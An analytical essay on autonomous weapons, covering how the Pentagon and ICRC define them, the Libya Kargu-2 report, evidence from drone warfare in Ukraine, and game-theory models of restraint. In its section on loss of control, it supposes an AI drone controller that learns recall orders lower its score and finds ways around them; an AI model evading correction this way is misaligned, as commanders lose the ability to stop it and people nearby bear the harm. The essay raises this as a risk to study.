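# Autonomous weapons: the danger of giving them up and the danger of losing control of them

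## What are states choosing between?

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Some are old and crude, such as the naval mine, which explodes under whichever ship sets it off. Newer ones use sensors and software, in some cases with machine learning, to distinguish targets from everything else. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Some governments fear that a country without autonomous weapons will lose to a country that has them. Others fear that the weapons will do things nobody ordered and that some of the harm will fall on people who had no say in building them, and many governments fear both outcomes.

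In a hypothetical case, two rival states share a disputed border, and each has several thousand attack drones. A pilot flies each drone by radio and approves each strike. Both armies also have jammers, which make a drone useless by cutting its link to the pilot. Engineers on each side have a software update ready that would let a drone search an area, recognise an armoured vehicle and attack it after losing contact with its pilot. Neither government has installed the update yet.

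If only one side installs the update, its drones keep fighting through the jamming while the other side's crash. If both install it, neither gains much advantage, and both have thousands of weapons near the border that may mistake a school bus for a troop carrier or react to each other faster than any officer can follow. Both governments might well prefer that nobody install it, but neither can see what software the other's drones carry.

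Political scientists use the term security dilemma for this situation, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and prompt them to arm. Neither government in the story has to want a war. The update is a defence against jamming for the side that installs it and a new threat to the side across the border. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, described the United States, Russia and several other countries speeding up their programmes, each claiming that it had to keep its adversaries from getting ahead. Haste worried him in particular, because a state in a hurry may field a weapon before it knows what the weapon can and can't do. (Whether rivals can escape the trap depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes, which game theory can make exact.)

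### Two definitions that almost agree

Much of the international debate uses wording from the Pentagon. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used "human operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, but the change matters little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

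The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, now defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same words. Its March 2026 position paper uses the phrases "once activated" and "without further human intervention" (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) covers weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, and explains how they work. Sensors detect heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. The weapon compares these readings with a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target, and strikes if they match.

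The ICRC and the Pentagon apply the definition differently. The ICRC is concerned that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The Pentagon asks whether an operator selected the target, which can be a single object or a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not any tank of a given model. A weapon intended to engage only what an operator has selected is "semi-autonomous" and is exempt from the stricter approval rules. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, while the ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Neither body requires a weapon to use artificial intelligence to count as autonomous.

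The Pentagon and the ICRC differ partly because the Pentagon was deciding which officials must approve a weapon, while the ICRC was working toward a treaty. Their shared wording has not produced agreement on which weapons count as autonomous weapons. In July 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described a dispute in which no one could agree on what the term means.

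Sources differ on how to classify ship-defence guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx, which can fire on its own at incoming missiles and aircraft. The ICRC counts such guns as autonomous weapons, at least in some modes. They also fit the Pentagon's category of "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon exempts them from senior review when they defend crewed ships or bases against objects arriving very fast or in overwhelming numbers. Klare did not consider the Phalanx fully autonomous, because it cannot go looking for targets and a crew is always there to take over.

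Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. According to a 2021 article from The Verge, reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Harpy can stay up for as long as nine hours, scanning for the emissions of air-defence radars, and dives onto any it finds. On a plain reading it meets both definitions, because the operator chooses an area and a class of emitter but not a particular radar. Its maker calls it autonomous. Jack McDonald of King's College London told The Verge that some people call loitering munitions autonomous weapons and others refuse to, because the line between "automated" and "autonomous" has moved over the decades. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn gave a reason to worry less about radar hunters than about newer machines. A child in the street does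 not carry a high-powered radar, he argued, but image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

Some drones steer themselves only in the last seconds of an attack. The pilot picks out a tank on the screen and locks on, and the software follows that tank even if jamming cuts the link. The ICRC and the Pentagon don't currently count these drones as autonomous weapons, because a person chose the target. Missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify. The Pentagon calls them semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The label therefore depends on how well people aim the weapon as well as on what it can do. If the same seeker were pointed at a larger area, with less knowledge of what was there, the missile would be hard to tell from a small Harpy.

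### In, on and out of the loop

People in this field describe human control in terms of a "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person can watch and stop attacks. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack in time.

How much control a human supervisor has over a weapon depends on how much time there is to intervene. A sailor with a cancel button has real control over a gun that fires once a minute, and much less over one that must hit a missile a few seconds away. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* concludes that militaries may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed, which would sacrifice some of the speed that makes them attractive. According to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, many of them are fixed in place,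 and most operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. The ICRC also sees militaries moving towards swarms, offensive uses and a wider range of targets.

The same drone can have a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. If it asks its pilot before striking, the human is in the loop. If its software is changed so that it strikes unless the pilot objects within ten seconds, the human is on the loop. If the enemy then jams the radio link, the pilot's objection can't reach the drone, and the human is out of the loop even though nobody has altered the drone. The US Department of Defense addressed this situation in 2012 by requiring that unmanned semi-autonomous weapons be designed not to pick new targets on their own after losing their link. The 2023 directive drops that rule. Under its definition, a drone designed to pick new targets on its own would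 not be semi-autonomous, and it would normally need senior approval.

### The Libya report

Outside observers can tell little about all this, as became clear in 2021, when news outlets around the world suggested that a drone might have hunted people on its own for the first time. Their source was two sentences from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on that country. The panel was describing a March 2020 offensive in which forces of the UN-recognised government, armed by Turkey, drove back troops loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that armed drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters, and that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. A pilot can fly it, or it can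 steer itself by machine vision.

The panel did not write that a drone acting alone had killed anyone, as WRVO (2021), a US public-radio station, pointed out at the time. The "or" leaves it unclear which weapon hit what. Its phrase about "significant casualties", which The Verge applied to Haftar's troops, seems on a close reading to refer to their air-defence systems. For the Kargu-2 itself the panel supplied an infographic and the date on which it identified the transfer, 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. (That does not rule out earlier use.)

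Specialists disagree about how to interpret the text. Kallenborn thought it heavily implied autonomous use, though in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) he granted that nobody knows whether the drone attacked people autonomously, only that it can. McDonald accepted that someone could use a Kargu-2 that way but saw no proof that anyone had, and noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle. The maker, STM, had advertised machine-learning software for use against vehicles and persons. After the panel's report, it denied any autonomous attack, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported. In remarks printed by EurAsian Times, STM's Guleryuz said the autonomous functions were only for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart. Telling humans from vehicles is a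 large part of selecting a target, so the denial is narrower than it sounds, and neither it nor the company's brochure deserves much trust.

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, concluded that it was impossible to say whether the threshold had been crossed in Libya. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* added that even a close look at the hardware won't always settle the question, because an autonomous drone looks just like a piloted one. That seems right. The evidence supports the claim that a weapon that may have been capable of autonomous attack was in Libya, but it doesn't establish that anyone used it that way. The word "first" is even less well supported, because the panel's own table of weapons sent to the same side includes a Harpy, which has at least as good a claim to the label.

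### What "running amok" can mean

Loss of control here means the use of force in a way that commanders did not intend and cannot stop in time. It can result from a technical failure, an interaction between weapons that are each working properly, or an AI system that pursues the wrong aim. People often treat these as one problem, but they require different remedies.

The most familiar danger is technical failure, in which a weapon hits something its users did not mean to hit because of a coding error, a broken sensor, a decoy, a hacker or a scene unlike anything in its tests. Klare mentions an experiment in which image-recognition software repeatedly classified a turtle as a rifle. Such errors are more likely in war than in peacetime tests because the enemy is trying to cause them. The Pentagon's directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the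 mission, and does not promise to eliminate them.

Autonomous weapons can escalate a conflict without any of them malfunctioning. In the border case, one side's drones might attack a vehicle, the other side's automated batteries fire on the launch site, and more drones respond to the batteries, all as instructed. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) compares this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs caused a trillion-dollar fall in share prices in about 36 minutes. It notes that in finance, some authority can impose a failsafe. No authority can do this for two hostile armies. Better testing also helps less here than with technical failure, because neither side can test its weapons against the software its rival is hiding.

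An AI system with the wrong aim is a more speculative danger, and Whittlestone and Clarke treat losing control to AI systems as separate from conflict and accident. Suppose an army trains an AI system to direct a fleet of drones and rewards it for keeping enemy radars from transmitting. The system might learn that recall orders lower its score and find ways around them. This could happen even if its sensors worked, its plans succeeded and no enemy machine had provoked it. A Harpy can't go wrong like this, because it reacts to a signal and does not plan. The worry applies to weapons directed by far more capable software, and the evidence for it comes from different sources.

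### Five options

States have more options than disarming or building autonomous weapons. A state that gave up these weapons would still have piloted drones, guided missiles and, under the usual definitions, drones that steer themselves onto a target a person has chosen.

A state can hold back from autonomous weapons without anyone else's consent. This spares it the risk of its own weapons failing, but does nothing about its rivals' autonomous weapons.

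A mutual ban would also bind a state's rivals. According to Klare, two dozen states wanted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banning fully autonomous weapons by 2019. The convention's consensus rule let a few states with advanced programmes block it, and Klare named Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC wants to prohibit those whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people. For the others, its 2021 statement, which Rešlová reproduces, proposed limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and use where civilians are present. It also proposed requiring that a human be able to supervise them and switch them off. These rules would probably allow a Phalanx. The border drones would have difficulty meeting them, since an armoured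 vehicle has people inside it and the search could last for hours over a road that civilians use. States have not yet agreed on any such text, and the CCW's parties are due to discuss the question again in Geneva in November 2026.

Researching autonomous weapons without fielding them is a middle course that gets less attention. The Pentagon's directive shows where the line could be drawn. It requires senior approval for most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, which it defines as making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests and exercises. A government could always withhold the second approval. Its engineers would stay current, and it would still be able to field the weapons later. But its rival would see a working prototype and a fleet of drones that might need only an update to become autonomous weapons. The rival would have reason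 to fear a breakout, a rapid move from keeping a limit to fielding the forbidden weapon.

The remaining option is an unrestricted build-up. US policy stops short of this by requiring reviews, but it doesn't prohibit any class of autonomous weapon outright, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. In 2023, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic listed ten states that were investing heavily in this technology while resisting a binding treaty: the United States, Australia, China, India, Iran, Israel, South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United Kingdom.

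## What does a state lose by forgoing autonomous weapons?

A state that forgoes autonomous weapons loses only the advantages that come from letting a weapon choose its own targets. Advocates often credit autonomous weapons with gains that come from drones in general or from better guidance, so it helps to consider each claimed benefit separately. The war in Ukraine is the best place to test these claims because both armies fly piloted and self-guiding drones in large numbers, and both now have some that can pick their own targets.

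Much of what outsiders know about these drones comes from people who are trying to sell something or win a war. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two Ukrainian companies that make AI-guided drones, says that AI can make a much weaker side "10,000 times more effective". Other people in the war give figures that are orders of magnitude smaller, and even those are uncertain.

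### Fighting through jamming

A jammer drowns out the pilot's radio signal with a stronger one on the same frequencies. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She reports that Russian troops put portable jammers on valuable equipment to protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and run high-powered stations that disrupt much larger areas. Ukraine's jammers also frequently interfere with its own drones. Hills and buildings block radio too, so a drone can lose contact with its pilot even when nobody is jamming it.

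Terminal guidance, the software that steers a drone onto a target its pilot has locked onto, solves much of this, and a state could renounce autonomous weapons and still use it. A Ukrainian deputy minister cited by Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, said the software usually takes over 500 to 1,000 metres from the target, the range at which Russia's front-line jammers tend to operate. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot who goes by the name Mex recalled a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank, and said his side couldn't have hit it without the extra guidance.

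Fibre-optic control is another way around jamming. The drone unreels a thin glass thread as it flies, and the video and commands travel through the thread, where a jammer can't reach them. The pilot also keeps control until impact, which isn't possible with terminal guidance once the link is gone. But the reel adds weight and limits the range, the thread can snag or snap, and every drone still needs its own pilot for the whole flight.

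Autonomous target selection helps when the control link fails before anyone has seen the target, or when the attacker wants no link. On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, so there was no control link to jam. The operators had picked the area, and one drone's software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks of a kind its makers had trained it to recognise. The drone missed, struck an apartment building and killed three people. Bondar told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians under fully autonomous targeting.

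One attack can't show how often such drones hit the targets they choose, but it is consistent with a warning from a Ukrainian specialist in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. He expected operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term. He argued that if a drone flies 200 kilometres on its own, an error along the way could make it a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

The value of beating jamming also depends on how much jamming there is. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that jamming was the main reason drones were missing their targets, as The Christian Science Monitor reported. Two years later, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps who helps lead its attacks on Russian supply roads said jamming made up roughly 10% of the effort to stop drones. The rest, he said in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind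 The Lines*, consists of nets, lookouts, interceptor drones and hundreds of people with shotguns. Nets and shotguns work just as well against a drone that has no pilot. The two accounts could both be right, since the official was talking about short-range drones at the front and the officer about roads far behind it.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the rate at which drones successfully engage their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS didn't measure these rates itself, but Bondar writes that several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed they were correct. She doesn't give a count of flights alongside the figures or a comparison of similar targets. A success also seems to mean landing within a "reasonable radius", so a drone that hits a tank but misses its weak spot would presumably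 count.

The choice of baseline probably exaggerates the gain. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. Going to 75% would roughly double a skilled pilot's success rate, while a novice's might rise fivefold or more. The early users of the guidance may also have been unrepresentative. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one for every 200 of the nearly two million drones it built that year, and the units that got them first may well have been better trained and supplied than most.

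The official who spoke to Reuters in July 2024 said that most units' hit rates had fallen to 30–50%, and new pilots' to as low as 10%, and predicted that AI-operated drones could reach about 80%. Bondar's interviewees, who gave the 80% figure later, may have confirmed it from experience or repeated a number that was already going around.

In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. This doesn't show whether accuracy improved, because the ministry gave no combat hit rate. Hits would also rise tenfold if the army flew ten times as many guided drones with the same accuracy.

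The same announcement described a trial by the ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster. Seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if it hit the target at least twice in three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

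This is better evidence than interviews, but three attempts are very few. If a drone hits with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, it passes with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 80% of the time would pass about 90% of the time. Six passes out of seven would be rather unlikely at a hit rate of 50%, not very surprising at 60%, and ordinary at 80%. The ministry's account mentions no jammers, decoys or gunfire, all of which would lower the hit rate in battle.

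Terminal guidance seems very likely to help, and to help beginners most, which is evidence for keeping it. But in the Ukrainian usage that CSIS describes, this last-mile navigation takes over after the operator has confirmed the target. The jump to 70–80% therefore comes mainly from drones that a state could keep after giving up autonomous weapons.

### Reacting faster than a person

Ukrainian drone pilots see their target late because the video signal is delayed, by two to three seconds according to CSIS. In that time, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres. A computer on board the drone avoids the delay.

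Interceptor drones have even less time. Ukraine uses them against the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds in large numbers and calls the Geran. In a head-on interception described by the newsletter Tech Wars, the two drones approach each other at a combined 485 kilometres an hour, or about 135 metres a second. If the interceptor's camera picked up the Shahed at 500 metres (a distance chosen for illustration), less than four seconds would remain. *One click from operator*, published by Euromaidan Press, describes a Ukrainian design that leaves the fast reactions to software. The operator selects the target with a single click, and the interceptor then flies out, recognises the target as it gets close and guides itself in.

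Missiles can arrive so quickly, and in such numbers, that a ship's crew could be killed while still approving shots. Here the gain does come from letting the machine select targets. Missile defense is also the easiest use of autonomous weapons to confine, since a gun like the Phalanx stays with its ship and crew. A ban with no exceptions would take this protection away, but the two-tier approach probably would not.

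Speed is a weaker reason to use autonomous weapons in attack. Armies want to shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it, but they spend much of that time sorting images, passing on reports and deciding which unit should shoot. Software can speed all of this up without choosing a target. In Ukraine, civilians who see a missile or drone overhead can report it through an app called ePPO, and a deputy defence minister said these reports appear on air-defence officers' maps in two to seven seconds. Removing the human decision to fire would save some more time, but it would have drawbacks in a crisis that need separate discussion.

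### One operator, many drones

A person can fly only one drone at a time, which matters a great deal to a country with too few soldiers. Letting one person operate several at once is the benefit of autonomy that depends most on weapons finding targets for themselves.

Azov's attacks on Russian supply roads come closest to showing what this would look like. Since early 2026 the corps has sent fixed-wing drones, including the American-made Hornet, after trucks and fuel tankers as far as 250 kilometres away. The Azov officer told TWZ that the software can recognise a type of vehicle and attack it without an operator, which lets his side launch several drones at once. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away and have AI direct them onto military targets as they find them (reported in Teslova, 2026,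 *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).

It's unclear how often the Hornets attack without a person's approval. The Azov officer said his corps' policy is for an operator to decide, because it does not want to rely too heavily on AI. The Hornet's maker, Perennial Autonomy, also makes a smaller drone called the Bumblebee, whose AI offers the operator targets to choose from. *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said the company does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement. But Ukrainian units modify their Hornets, so the drones they fly may not reflect the company's position. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) cautions that the precise role of AI in these strikes is very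 hard to establish.

If the officer's account is right, Ukraine gets much of the benefit with a human in the loop, because the software does the slow work of searching and leaves a person only the quick task of approving attacks. Suppose 60 drones search for an hour, each finds one vehicle, and an operator needs 20 seconds to check each one. The checks take 20 minutes in total, so one operator could replace most of the 60 pilots. But if 15 of the drones reach the same convoy in the same minute, the operator can approve only three attacks, and the other 12 drones have to circle or lose their targets. More operators would help. Weapons that needed no approval would remove the bottleneck, and they could also work where no video gets back to an operator. Azov's method needs a link, and the corps has fitted its drones with Starlink satellite terminals and other equipment that it won't name.

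According to the officer, the drones are hard to jam at least partly because they have better links. This complicates the claim in *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, that AI guidance makes these drones immune to jamming by removing the need for a link.

The campaign appears to be hurting Russia. The RSIS commentary counts 130 strikes on supply vehicles in May 2026, the month in which Russia had its first net loss of territory in years. The officer's reports of fuel shortages make it plausible that the drones contributed to that loss, though the timing doesn't prove they caused it. Russian troops have painted trucks in zebra stripes to confuse the drones' software, which suggests they take it seriously.

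The same commentary describes a 2025 NATO exercise in which Ukrainian drone operators, playing the enemy, "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and put two battalions out of action in a day. This suggests that armies without drones or defences against them are vulnerable. But people controlled the drones, so the exercise is much weaker evidence about armies that have drones but lack autonomous ones.

### Cheaper strikes and fewer soldiers at risk

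CSIS reports that guided drones can often do with one or two aircraft what used to take eight or nine. This saving follows almost directly from the hit rates, so it isn't separate evidence, and it is wrong if they are wrong. A drone that hits with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average, which is between five and ten at 10–20% and about 1.3 or 1.4 at 70–80%.

United24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They’re Already Winning* gives a price of $448 for a drone with Azhnyuk's guidance module. RBC-Ukraine puts the module at $50 to $100 and calls this less than 10% of the price of a typical drone, although it is 11% to 22% of $448. If the same drone costs about $400 without the module, a novice who hits 15% of the time would spend roughly $2,700 per hit, and a skilled pilot who hits 40% of the time would spend roughly $1,000. Guided drones that hit 75% of the time would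 cost about $600 per hit. The module saves money in both cases, but much less for a skilled pilot. These savings don't require the drone to choose its own target.

Attackers can also win by forcing the defender to use more resources on defence. The Azov officer said that Russia has begun posting people with shotguns every 50 metres along its most important roads. Guarding 100 kilometres of road this way would take 2,000 people. Longer-range drones make the problem worse by widening the area Russia has to guard, and so do larger numbers of drones. Autonomous target selection adds to the pressure mainly by letting a small army launch more drones.

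Ukrainian officers told CSIS that their central aim is to take soldiers out of direct combat, which CSIS calls an existential necessity for a country facing a much larger army. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People controlled all the machines remotely, so the attack kept soldiers out of the assault without using autonomy.

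The pilots are still in danger because the enemy hunts them. A US Army officer quoted by Rozouvan said that soldiers can use a Bumblebee to follow a hostile drone back to its launch point and find its operator. A crew whose drones picked their own targets could launch them and leave. Terminal guidance protects crews less, since someone has to stay connected until the drone has locked onto its target, although the operator of a long-range drone with a satellite link can sit far from the front. Letting drones pick their own targets would save more lives, but probably few compared with the number remote control has already saved.

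### What the Pentagon fears

Pentagon officials justify autonomous weapons less by cost or casualties than by what rivals might do. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how its forces choose targets. According to a passage quoted by Bloomberg News, which obtained the unpublished document, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine describes a current practice in which a human in the loop initiates actions, and an expected move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

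This is a forecast, hedged with a "may", in a chapter on the future, and it doesn't order anyone to field anything. The document also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Even so, the passage expresses the fear of being outmatched about as plainly as an official document can. It makes American choices depend on what rivals can do, and by that reasoning a rival's progress justifies autonomous weapons even if they have shown little advantage over supervised ones. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress, reasoned similarly in its 2021 final report. It opposed a worldwide ban, partly because it didn't trust Russia or China to honour one.

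The Pentagon is also reorganising itself around unmanned weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October 2027. Creating a full combatant command requires legislation, but if Congress is slow, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

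The command's name may be misleading. Its approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces quickly while "winning the cost exchange", and the wording Vincent quotes doesn't mention weapons choosing their own targets. The command could spend years buying drones that people fly, or it could become the office that pushes hardest for the systems the doctrine foresees.

### What Russia and China have

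The advances of one adversary, Russia, are well documented. As recently as May 2025, Russian developers announcing serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, said it homed in on targets that operators had picked, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The attack on Zaporizhzhia came fourteen months later. Investigators could inspect the wreckage and read the unencrypted code that specified what the drone's makers had trained it to attack.

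Later reports suggest that this wasn't a one-off. In October 2026 Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Ukrainian forces were detecting dozens of Molniya drones near Zaporizhzhia every day. UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* reports his view that they can navigate by landmarks and carry out some tasks without constant contact with an operator. Neither ability requires a drone to choose its own target, so the daily count may include some that don't. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia attacked Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets with no operator. The American analyst Rob Lee also sees AI-equipped drones in use against both cities, but he notes in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*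 (2026) that automatic target recognition still produces a significant number of errors.

Much of this comes from Ukrainian officials and analysts, who have reasons to stress the threat, though the wreckage is harder to dismiss. Together, their accounts and the wreckage are good evidence that Russia fields autonomous weapons by any common definition, but much weaker evidence that the weapons work well.

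China's weapons are harder to judge because Chinese forces aren't fighting a war that would leave wreckage for investigators to take apart. Outsiders can mostly only guess how well a Chinese drone would pick its targets in battle. Harvard's clinic counted China among the states investing heavily in this technology. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a working exchange of knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which could help Chinese engineers learn from the war in Ukraine.

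### How long would an advantage last?

Hegseth's planners named their effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which an outnumbered English army with longbows beat the French. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war. Critics of the race for autonomous weapons similarly say that whoever takes the lead in drones won't keep it for long, because the technology is cheap and spreads quickly.

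Ukraine's experience mostly supports them. Investigators found that two of the Zaporizhzhia drones contained an Nvidia minicomputer that sells for as little as $249. Ukrainian engineers build on open-source software, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies now make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026). The Azov officer said that equipment can go out of date within three months, as the enemy jams new frequencies or blocks satellite navigation. CSIS says an adversary can copy hardware in weeks, but argues that encryption protects Ukraine's lead in software for longer. This may be true of the particular programs. But Russia didn't need Ukraine's code to build drones that find targets, because it could train its own software on its own images.

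There is less evidence about armed groups. Kempkey and colleagues report that drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones. But the attacks had multiplied before those reports appeared, and Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill has spread so far, not knowledge of AI. Cheap computers and open software make it plausible that armed groups will adopt autonomous targeting, but this is still a prediction.

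If the critics are right that every lead is brief, the case for racing to be first is weaker, since the winner has an advantage for only a few months before it faces the same weapon. But brief leads do much less to support forgoing autonomous weapons. If the weapons spread to everyone else, a state that renounced them must face them without having its own for as long as they remain useful. A good defence would shorten that period, and a state without autonomous weapons can still use nets, shotguns and interceptors.

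A state that held back could also try to catch up once it needed to, and the time this takes may matter more than who was first. An army that already had thousands of suitable drones, trained crews and tested software might need only weeks. One that had also stopped research would lack images of enemy equipment to train its software on. Ukraine has collected many such images through years of fighting, and Bondar warns that countries without such a source have to start collecting data well in advance.

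## Why might states build weapons that all would rather not face?

In the border case, both governments might install software that neither wants to face. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when restraint can last.

### A game with four outcomes

Suppose each of two states either builds autonomous weapons or forgoes them. If both forgo them, each gets zero. A state that builds alone gains a military advantage *a* but runs the risk *r* that its own weapons go wrong, so it gets *a* − *r*. A state that forgoes them alone loses *e* because it is exposed to a better-armed rival and *s* from the rival's accidents, so it gets −*e* − *s*. If both build, their advantages cancel out and each loses *R*, which covers accidents on both sides and whatever the two sets of weapons do to each other.

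If its rival forgoes the weapons, a state does better to build them when *a* is greater than *r*. If its rival builds them, the state does better to build them too when *R* is less than *e* + *s*. The table shows one state's payoffs for different values of the dangers *r* and *R*, with *a* = 4, *e* = 5 and *s* = 1 throughout. All the numbers are invented.

| Dangers | Rival forgoes: build / forgo | Rival builds: build / forgo | Better choice |
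|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1, *R* = 3 | 3 / 0 | −3 / −6 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| *r* = 5, *R* = 5 | −1 / 0 | −5 / −6 | Do what the rival does |
| *r* = 5, *R* = 8 | −1 / 0 | −8 / −6 | Forgo, whatever the rival does |

When *r* is 1 and *R* is 3, both states build and both end up with −3, although they could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to build doesn't help, because each state would gain by breaking it whether or not the other kept its own.

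When *r* and *R* are both 5, neither state wants to build alone, but neither wants to be the only one without the weapons. If the rival forgoes with probability *p*, forgoing is worth −6(1 − *p*) on average and building is worth −*p* − 5(1 − *p*). Forgoing is at least as good once *p* reaches 50%. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. (*R* is less than *r* + *s* here, which would make sense if a state's own machines stopped some of its rival's strays. With *r* at 4.5 and *R* at 5.5, which do add up, the threshold is still 50%.)

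When *r* is 5 and *R* is 8, a state loses less by staying out, even if its rival is armed.

In the remaining case, the danger is small for a lone builder but very large if both states build, as when *r* = 1 and *R* = 8. Each state would like to be the only builder, but would back down if it were sure the other would build. This is the game of chicken, in which each side gains by convincing the other that it won't back down. A government might do that by fielding its weapons early and in public.

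The weapons are equally useful in every row of the table, and only the danger changes. Nobody knows the true danger in advance, so each government has to act on what it believes. Suppose an optimistic government believes that *r* is 1 and *R* is 3, while its more cautious rival believes that both are 5. The optimistic government will build. Its overconfidence is enough to arm both, because the cautious government, which would have preferred mutual restraint, expects its rival to build and so builds too.

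Convincing only one government of the danger can also hurt that government. If the cautious government came to believe *R* was 8, it would stay out and get −6. If the optimistic government turned out to be right about the risks, the cautious one would have got only −3 by building. Warnings about autonomous weapons help most when both rivals believe them.

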